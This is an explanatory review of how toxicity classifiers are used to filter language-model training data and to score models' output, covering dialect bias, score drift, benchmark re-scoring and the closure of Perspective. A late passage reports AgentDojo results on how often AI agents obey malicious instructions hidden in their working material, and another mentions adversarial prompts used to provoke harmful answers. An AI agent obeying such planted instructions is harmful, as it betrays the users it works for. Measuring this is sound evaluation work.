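Developers of large language models also use toxicity scores to choose training text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, some of them abusive or pornographic. To keep such pages out, a developer scores every page and removes those above a threshold, including any the classifier wrongly flags. Hartmann and colleagues name Google, DeepMind and, with a related method, Cohere among the companies that have reported doing this.

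### How developers filter web pages

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Google researchers used one to build C4, a widely used collection of English web pages from 2019, dropping every page that contained a word from a list originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of C4 with and without this step. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the text. Longer pages have more chances to contain a banned word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

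A developer who filters with a toxicity classifier has to pick a threshold, and the same threshold can remove very different amounts of text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Perspective scored 0.6% of C4's pages at 0.5 or more. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used a threshold of 0.5 on a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with the word list, and this removed 24% of the data. The pages that the word list would have removed may explain much of the gap, and the two teams may also have handled long pages differently. If Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, anyone who sent it whole pages was filtering them by their opening lines.

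A developer can also prompt a large language model to rate each page. The prompt can specify what to remove, but rating billions of pages this way is expensive, and the models make many mistakes too.

Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known language models released by early 2023. Developers had filtered the training data of all 17 for quality, for example by favouring pages that resemble Wikipedia, but had filtered only four for toxicity. They used a classifier to filter for toxicity in only one of those four, Google's LaMDA. There is less public information about newer commercial models. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 open collections of training text but not the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, which outsiders cannot get.

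### What the filters removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted C4's pages by dialect, using the same tweet-based model as the 2019 study of bias in hate speech labels. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

They also grouped 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the words for social groups that they checked, those for sexual orientations had the strongest link with removal. In a small sample that they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage.

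The dialect figures are less reliable, because they come from a classifier that Dodge and colleagues ran outside its training domain. Deas and colleagues later checked the dialect model on C4 by having three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 pages that it had picked out. The model was wrong most often when it was most confident. Of the pages to which it gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, 45% had recognisable features of the dialect, compared with only 23% of those at 0.9 or more. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and names of rappers.

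The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that share vocabulary with certain tweets. Some of those pages are rap lyrics, which probably contain more banned words than everyday writing in the dialect, so the rate for everyday writing could be lower. The word list also explains little of the dialect's rarity in C4, because restoring every removed page would raise the dialect's share from 0.07% to 0.11%, by Deas and colleagues' count.

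Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which score text for language, toxicity or general quality. They used equal numbers of pages in the two dialects from RedPajama-v2, an open collection of lightly filtered web text. Thirteen filters gave the African American English pages lower average scores, which makes a developer more likely to drop those pages. But the researchers had selected pages with a dialect probability of at least 0.8, and fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range actually contained the dialect. Some of the difference may therefore come from junk that any developer would want to remove.

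A second test avoided this problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep transcribed conversations between speakers of the dialect than their tweets or hip-hop lyrics. The test had no white-aligned texts for comparison, so it can't show how large the bias is, but it suggests that the filters react strongly to the type of text as well as to the dialect.

### Models trained on filtered text

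Audits of this kind don't show whether removing the pages affects the trained model. Welbl and colleagues trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, one on all of C4 and three on what remained after filtering with Perspective. To measure toxic output, they gave each model 100,000 openings from web text, generated 25 short continuations of each, and checked whether Perspective scored at least one of the 25 above 0.5. They also measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

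| Filter threshold | Pages kept | At least one toxic continuation, toxic openings | At least one toxic continuation, harmless openings | Loss on pages scoring below 0.1 | Loss on pages scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

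People who rated samples of the output also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement is not only an effect of using Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the output.

The mildest filter barely affected the model's predictions of harmless pages. With the strictest filter, the model predicted C4 only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

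Filtering also raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses as well as it predicted those about male actors, but filtering raised loss more on the sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Training a model on a random 22% of the pages would help separate the effect of selecting pages by Perspective score from the effect of having so little text.

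Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on data filtered with Perspective at more usual thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. Stricter filtering made the models' output less toxic but also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The best model on every recognition test was trained on data from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed. Two of the test sets came from the adversarial collection used to train ManoWhisper's hate speech classifier.

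Most question answering suffered too. The average score fell by 1.2% at a threshold of 0.7 and by 2.7% at 0.3, a threshold that removed 39% of the data. Longpre and colleagues say the smaller amount of data may be responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 54% of the same collection raised the average by 0.7%. Pages with high toxicity scores also tended to be long and well written by the measures used. In the Pile, another large collection, books had the most toxic and sexual content and were also among the sources with the highest quality scores, so filtering out toxicity also removes some novels.

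*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found much larger differences between dialects. Hartmann and colleagues cite this study as evidence about filtering training corpora, but Xu and colleagues modified an already trained model, GPT-2, rather than filtering a corpus. They used four methods to make it less toxic, including fine-tuning it on harmless comments and steering its output with a toxicity classifier. They then measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, on harmless tweets. Steering with a classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority groups. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

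Xu and colleagues blame training labels that associate the dialect and identity words with toxicity. Since all four methods depended on such labels, this explanation is plausible, and it gives reason to expect some harm from pretraining filters too. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because few developers would use a setting that makes a model 400 times worse on one dialect.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

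After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to be polite and helpful before people use it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether filtering the pretraining data makes that later step harder. Li and colleagues start from the idea that each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than independent directions, so some directions overlap. They measured a concept's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means indistinguishable. In a toy model, the overlap fell as the concept became more common in the training data.

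If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it can't easily suppress it without disturbing something else. To test this, the researchers trained versions of a language model with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares the models trained on 0% and 10% 4chan posts, using openings that mention minority groups. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100.

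| Later treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

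Steering here means pushing the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The weak steering row is the most persuasive, because the model with 4chan data ended up less than half as toxic at almost the same loss. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity but made that model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. With fine-tuning on example answers, a common method, the benefit was small.

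The researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the prompts worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues used a small model, two training runs per mixture and a single source of toxic text, which is too little evidence for the "definitive answer" they say they give on whether to filter toxic data. Elsewhere they sensibly advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment. Their result does agree with Longpre and colleagues' finding that models recognise toxicity better when trained on more of it.

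### Errors, side effects and the case for filtering

A better classifier would fix only some of these problems. It would wrongly remove fewer pages about same-sex marriage and prevent at least some of the harm to minority dialects. But even a perfect filter would leave a model with few examples of abuse, and probably worse at recognising it. The 4chan experiment is the best evidence for this effect, because Li and colleagues chose the toxic text by its source, so Perspective's mistakes about individual pages didn't affect the selection.

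Classifiers flag harmless mentions of minorities, but people also direct a lot of real abuse at minorities, so even a perfect filter would remove a larger share of the text that mentions them than of other text. No study here separates the two effects. To do so, researchers would need to have people label a sample of the removed pages, then compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained after restoring the harmless pages.

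Many of the removals were also a deliberate tradeoff. Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter dropped 15% of C4, but Perspective gave just 0.6% of C4 a score of 0.5 or more, so about 96% of the dropped pages had scores below 0.5. A developer with billions of pages can reasonably give up many harmless ones to catch a few toxic ones. That loss is harder to justify for a dialect that makes up less than 0.1% of the collection.

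Filtering still has benefits. The filter at 0.2 reduced toxic continuations of toxic openings just over half as much as the strictest filter did, with little loss of performance on harmless text. Raters found the filtered models' writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before. The developer scores each page once and needs only a classifier that ranks pages reasonably well, because nobody is reporting the scores as a rate. Filtering also protects people who get the model without later measures to reduce toxicity. Someone who downloads a model can switch off steering, and without steering the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one.

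Developers can also filter the output. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a separate classifier accepted. With 25 final continuations per opening, at least one was toxic for 31% of toxic openings and 5% of harmless ones. Both rates were lower than with the strictest training filter. Combining that filter with output filtering lowered them to 8% and 1%.

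Output filtering raised loss by a similar amount for every group (0.09 to 0.13), but this is weak evidence that it treated them evenly. Welbl and colleagues proved that even a biased filter may raise loss only slightly. If a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of possible texts of n tokens (words or parts of words), it can't raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε)/n. With ε at 1% and n at 100, the limit is about 0.05, even if the classifier flags every mention of an actress.

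### Podcast transcripts as training data

Ruest and colleagues, who built ManoWhisper, argue that video and podcast platforms automatically transcribe manosphere shows, that web scrapers can collect the transcripts, and that language models trained on this unfiltered text may reproduce its misogyny. They call for "more rigorous content filtering" and more openness about training data.

The podcast transcripts collected by Ruest and colleagues show that a great deal of manosphere rhetoric exists, and the passages they quote leave little doubt that some of it is violently misogynistic. The rest of their argument is conjecture, because they have not searched a training collection for the transcripts or tested whether a model repeats them. They leave open how much manosphere rhetoric current training data contains. The studies they cite find extremist material in web collections generally, which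 makes it plausible that podcasts are an important source but doesn't establish it.

They also write that manosphere podcasts make up a "significant portion" of the openly accessible speech data online, but they don't give a total for comparison. At 150 words a minute, their 100,000 hours come to about 900 million words. Even if every word had been included, that would be about 0.6% of C4 and 0.03% of Dolma, a newer open collection of three trillion tokens. The smallest share of 4chan text that Li and colleagues added was 5%. Small amounts could still matter for topics that few other sources discuss, but many other sources discuss women.

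Ruest and colleagues plan to search their transcripts and the output of language models for phrases such as "false accusations" and "tradwife". Matches won't show where a model learned the phrases, because journalists and feminist critics use them too. Longer matches would be better evidence. Deas and colleagues searched C4 for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from hip-hop lyrics and found eight-token matches in about 12% of the pages that the dialect model had picked out. The same method could find podcast transcripts in open collections, although differences between transcription programs would make it miss some.

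If transcripts turn out to be common in training data, a filter for them would need a definition of misogyny that settles difficult cases such as benevolent sexism and quoted abuse. It would also need human labels on a random sample of all kinds of podcasts, since a developer would run it on shows about childbirth and interviews with rape survivors as well as on transcripts of Andrew Tate. Labelling only manosphere episodes would make the filter's precision look too high. Ruest and colleagues do not propose using ManoWhisper's misogyny classifier for this purpose, and it would be a risky choice because it flagged many harmless template sentences about women.

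The developer would also have to decide whether to remove whole episodes or only the flagged passages. If one flag removed a whole episode, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand would remove about 45% of harmless 600-sentence episodes, assuming independent errors. Removing only the flagged passages would avoid most of that loss.

Even accurate labels would not show that filtering improves the model. To test this, a developer could train one model on all the transcripts, another on the filtered ones and a third with the same amount of text removed at random. People would then judge each model's output for misogyny and test how well the model recognises misogyny. Recognition matters because Ruest and colleagues are particularly concerned about language models that moderate content, and Longpre and colleagues' filtered models got worse at the skill that moderation requires.

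## Re-scoring studies: what happens when the scores grade AI models

To tell whether filtering works, researchers have to check what the trained model writes, which is far too much for people to read. So they prompt the model, run a toxicity classifier on its replies and report a toxicity rate, as Welbl and colleagues did with Perspective. The rate then appears in a table next to other models' rates, some of them years old.

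### How a toxicity evaluation works

The best-known source of prompts is RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and others published in 2020. They took about 100,000 sentences from a collection of web text, using Perspective scores to pick 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then split each sentence in two. The model being tested receives the first part and writes 25 continuations, and a classifier scores each one. Researchers report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts.

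Suppose one of the 25 continuations of a prompt scores 0.8 and the others score 0.1. The toxic fraction, the share of continuations scoring above 0.5, is 4%. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the highest scores for each prompt, so this prompt contributes 0.8. The prompt also counts towards the toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

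The maximum toxicity score and the toxicity probability both grow with the number of continuations, just as longer podcast episodes were more likely to contain a flag. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of continuations, independently of one another, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a toxicity probability of 22% with 25 continuations per prompt.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in November 2022, used 1,000 of these prompts with five continuations each, so its maximum toxicity scores are not comparable with those from studies that used 25 continuations. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, also found that HELM counted identical toxic continuations once but still divided by five. A model that repeated one toxic continuation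 five times would have a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt instead of 100%.

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) gave 30,000 of the prompts to each of four chat models and scored the replies with Detoxify. Chat models write little that a classifier flags. In a pilot run with 2,000 prompts, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.003 on average, and the highest-scoring tenth of its replies averaged only 0.02. When toxic replies are this rare, a few false alarms can decide which of two models looks worse.

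### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and gave users no way to keep using an older version. It had a mailing list for announcements but said it could not notify users of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues sent the RealToxicityPrompts texts to Perspective again in February 2023 to measure how the retraining had changed the scores.

| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
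|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Harmless prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless, and 232 changed from harmless to toxic. Threat scores shifted about twice as much as toxicity scores.

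Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The new version may well have been more accurate, but mixing its scores with the old version's still spoils a comparison.

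HELM had this problem because its maintainers scored each model when they added it and kept that score. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the saved continuations of all 37 models. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, counting from the least toxic, because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its toxic fraction stayed at 10.1%.

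A change of 1.7 percentage points can move a model twelve places only if the models are very close together. After the re-scoring, the 18 models from 17th to 34th place all had toxic fractions between 8.3% and 10.1%. Each figure was based on at most 5,000 continuations, which gives a 95% range of at least ±0.8 points. The order within this group would therefore have been uncertain with any classifier. The top of the ranking was more stable, and Cohere's models took most of the first places before and after the re-scoring. Pozzobon and colleagues worked at Cohere and its research lab, but they published their code and data for others to check.

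The prompts need re-scoring as well as the continuations, because the old scores also determined which prompts counted as toxic. Re-scoring only the continuations of Luminous-supreme, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, did not change its toxic fractions. Re-scoring the prompts too raised its toxic fraction from 8.5% to 11.7% on toxic prompts and from 2.7% to 3.0% on harmless ones. This is probably because many of HELM's borderline prompts moved from the toxic group to the harmless group. They were milder than the prompts that stayed in the toxic group and harsher than those already in the harmless group, so moving them raised both averages.

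Old scores can also make a new method look better than it is. The developers of UDDIA, a technique for making a model's output less toxic, took their competitors' results from a 2021 paper. A few months after UDDIA's publication, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the outputs of all the methods. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA compared less favorably with the other methods than it had in the published comparison.

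They recommend that a benchmark's maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and re-score it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, all the earlier models need re-scoring. Checking the fixed set takes little effort and would also reveal unannounced changes to an LLM judge.

### Two forums that differ in misogyny

Consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether Detoxify could detect a known difference in misogyny. They fine-tuned one copy of Pythia, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, on posts from r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates" that Reddit banned in 2017. They fine-tuned another copy on posts from r/ForeverAlone, a Reddit forum where people discuss loneliness and trouble with relationships. Earlier qualitative research had found that the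 forums covered similar topics but that r/Incels was much more misogynistic.

The researchers wanted to use Perspective, but Jigsaw did not raise their limit of one request per second. At that rate, scoring 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts would have taken 29 days per model. They used Detoxify instead, and also counted continuations containing words from a list that Tracie Farrell and others had compiled to study misogyny on forums such as Reddit's.

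| Model | Detoxify: expected maximum toxicity (0–100) | Detoxify: continuations above 0.5 | Continuations with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia | 49.4 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Trained on r/ForeverAlone | 76.7 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Trained on r/Incels | 35.1 | 12.0% | 9.4% |

Training on r/Incels made the model less toxic than before by expected maximum toxicity, but the most toxic of the three by the share of continuations scoring above 0.5. Both results are possible if the toxic continuations are concentrated on certain prompts. If the r/Incels model's toxic continuations (12% of the total) were spread evenly, about 96% of prompts would have at least one among their 25. But with an expected maximum of 35, at most 70% of prompts can have one.

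Snoswell and colleagues conclude that Detoxify could not meaningfully distinguish the two fine-tuned models, but that the word list could. That conclusion is slightly too harsh. Detoxify's share above 0.5 put the models in the expected order, and its identity attack score separated them more sharply than the word list did, flagging 0.80% of the r/Incels model's continuations and 0.33% of the other's. But the expected maximum for identity attack again made the r/Incels model look better, and a researcher who didn't already know the forums could not have told which summary to trust.

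The word list was developed for communities like these, so it may partly measure incel jargon. The largest gap between the two models was in the "stoicism" category (1.67% against 0.16%), and the list also includes categories for racism and homophobia. It matched 5.7% of the original model's continuations, more than half of them in the physical violence category, whose words are common in ordinary news. The list put the two models in the expected order, but 9.4% is not a credible estimate of how often the r/Incels model wrote something misogynistic. Snoswell and colleagues call their results preliminary and had not yet read the continuations systematically. The expected order comes from research on the forums' posts, so the models' output may have differed less than the forums did.

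### Scores near the ceiling

Another weakness of expected maximum toxicity is that it depends on the highest scores, which are hard to tell apart. Detoxify gives all clearly toxic texts a score just below 1. In Zhou's data, a passage about live-streaming a murder and a football fan's sweary complaint about his team's defeats both scored at least 0.995. Anyone testing a model's safety would want to distinguish the two.

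Zhou wanted to know whether models with similar averages differ in their rare extremes. The standard statistic for this is the tail index, which describes how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. A positive index means that very extreme values remain fairly common (a heavy tail), while a negative index means that values have a fixed upper limit. When Zhou used the highest-scoring 5% of replies, the index was between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models. Those values imply very heavy tails, which are impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. When Zhou used only the highest 1%, the estimate for one model, Mistral-Nemo, changed to −1.0 because many of its scores were close to 1.

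Zhou spread out the top of the scale by converting each score *s* to ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which turns 0.995 into 5.3 and 0.9995 into 7.6. On the new scale, the estimates for the highest 1% were between −0.18 and 0, so the heavy tails had been an artefact. The conversion makes the statistics valid, but the scores still don't measure severity.

Small samples were misleading too. In the 2,000-prompt pilot, adding noise to the Qwen model's input appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Averages were more informative. Mistral-Nemo's average score, and the average of its highest-scoring tenth, were 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the other models.

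### Results that nobody can recalculate

Re-scoring is possible only if someone has kept the texts. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) used public material to try to reconstruct a published result for each of 124 tests in Inspect Evals, a public collection that the UK AI Security Institute helped create. They succeeded for only 14. For most of the other 110, they lacked essential material, such as the models' answers or an LLM judge's individual decisions.

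One of the 110 is BOLD, a test of bias in the text that models generate. Its documentation reports GPT-4o-mini's results for toxicity, sentiment and regard (how favourably a text portrays a group). Qin and Tong stopped mainly because these are different constructs and can't be treated as alternative measures of one thing. They also could not have reconstructed the toxicity result on its own, because nobody had released the 7,200 texts behind the figures or the toxicity classifier from the original BOLD paper. Running Detoxify on new GPT-4o-mini texts would give a new result without checking the old one.

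None of this shows that the 110 results are wrong, and some of the missing files may exist in places that Qin and Tong didn't search. But if a classifier later turns out to have a serious fault, nobody can work out how much the fault affected a result whose texts are missing.

### One tool in several roles

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to select the sentences, sort the prompts and score the continuations. A model's developer might also have used it to filter the training data. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective. They call this circular evaluation, because Perspective's consistent mistakes become part of the standard for judging the result.

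Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 20 contain crude insults and another 20 express misogyny in calm language. The classifier detects all the insults and none of the calm misogyny. A developer uses it to filter the training data, and the new model writes two insulting replies and 20 calmly misogynistic ones. Toxic replies fell by 90% according to the classifier, from 20 to 2, but the real reduction was 45%, from 40 to 22.

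A classifier's false alarms can also make a model seem to improve. If the classifier flags harmless sentences about gay people, filtering makes the model less likely to write them, and its toxicity score improves.

The mechanism is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for it is qualitative, and they don't estimate how much it has distorted published results. It can't explain every improvement, because human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study also found the filtered models less toxic. Using Detoxify for the final test would do little to expose shared errors, because it was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Human labels on a random sample of replies would help expose them.

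### When rankings survive a poor scale

A classifier can give misleading rates and still rank models correctly. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, November 2026) provides some evidence of this. The team compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four versions that had added safety measures, two of them the team's own. They scored the images with a classifier called LlavaGuard, then rescored the same images with three other classifiers.

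| Classifier | Unmodified | SAFREE | SLD | TIDIER, prompts only | TIDIER, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| MHSC | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Q16 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The unmodified generator's score ranges from 0.22 to 0.44 depending on the classifier, so none of these numbers can be taken as the true rate of hateful images. The ranking of the methods barely changes, though. The other classifiers' rankings correlate with LlavaGuard's at 0.90, 0.975 and 0.90, and only SAFREE and SLD ever swap places. The relative improvement is also similar, with the full method scoring 64% below the unmodified generator on LlavaGuard and about 59% below it on each of the other three.

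With only five versions to rank, a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. The researchers also developed the winning method themselves. The comparison has no human labels, so all four classifiers could be missing the same kinds of image. Even so, this comparison is a better check than using a second classifier trained on the same data as the first.

The comparison was also relatively easy. All five versions used the same underlying generator and prompts, so each classifier probably made similar errors on all of them. Similar error rates shrink the differences between models but keep the models in the same order, as in the podcast arithmetic. Unrelated models can differ more in style, so a classifier's errors may also differ between them. In Fiedler's test with exam answers, for example, the LLM judge marked one model's answers much less accurately than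 the other's, which reversed the result. The differences between models also have to be larger than the sampling error, and many in the lower half of HELM's ranking were not.

A clear winner is usually safer to report than a full ranking. Qin and Tong illustrate this with AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest attack success rate under all five scoring rules they tried. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Counting only runs in which the agent completed the user's task reversed the order, with 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

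### After Perspective closes

From 1 January 2027, nobody will be able to add a new model to a Perspective-based ranking or re-score old outputs to check a published result. The archive of 5.9 million scores released by Hartmann and colleagues preserves part of the record. It contains identifiers but no texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some of the social media posts may no longer be accessible. The archive is also a snapshot, so it doesn't include the scores that earlier versions of Perspective gave the same texts. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and labelling instructions, which would help researchers reproduce old scores and explain their biases.

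Switching to an open model such as Detoxify avoids silent retraining, but its scores are not interchangeable with Perspective's. Snoswell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the two tools' toxicity scores on the RealToxicityPrompts texts, but only 0.56 for identity attack, 0.51 for threat and 0.42 for severe toxicity. Researchers who used Perspective's identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech therefore have no close substitute in Detoxify.

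Detoxify tended to give lower scores than Perspective, so switching to it with the same threshold would usually reduce the share of texts flagged. The comparison used Perspective's scores from 2020, and later versions of Perspective also gave lower scores, so the gap may have narrowed. Detoxify covers seven languages and Perspective covers 18.

LLM judges can apply a study's own definition, but a company that offers one as a service could still retrain it without telling researchers. Hartmann and colleagues want anyone who uses an LLM judge to publish its settings and full instructions. Publishing them makes the method easier to repeat but doesn't make the labels correct. A developer who uses the same LLM to filter training data and grade the finished model also recreates the circular evaluation that Perspective made possible.

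Until 31 December, anyone who has saved a model's outputs can score them with both Perspective and its replacement. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how much of a later change in scores comes from switching classifiers. People can still label a random sample of the same outputs after Perspective closes.
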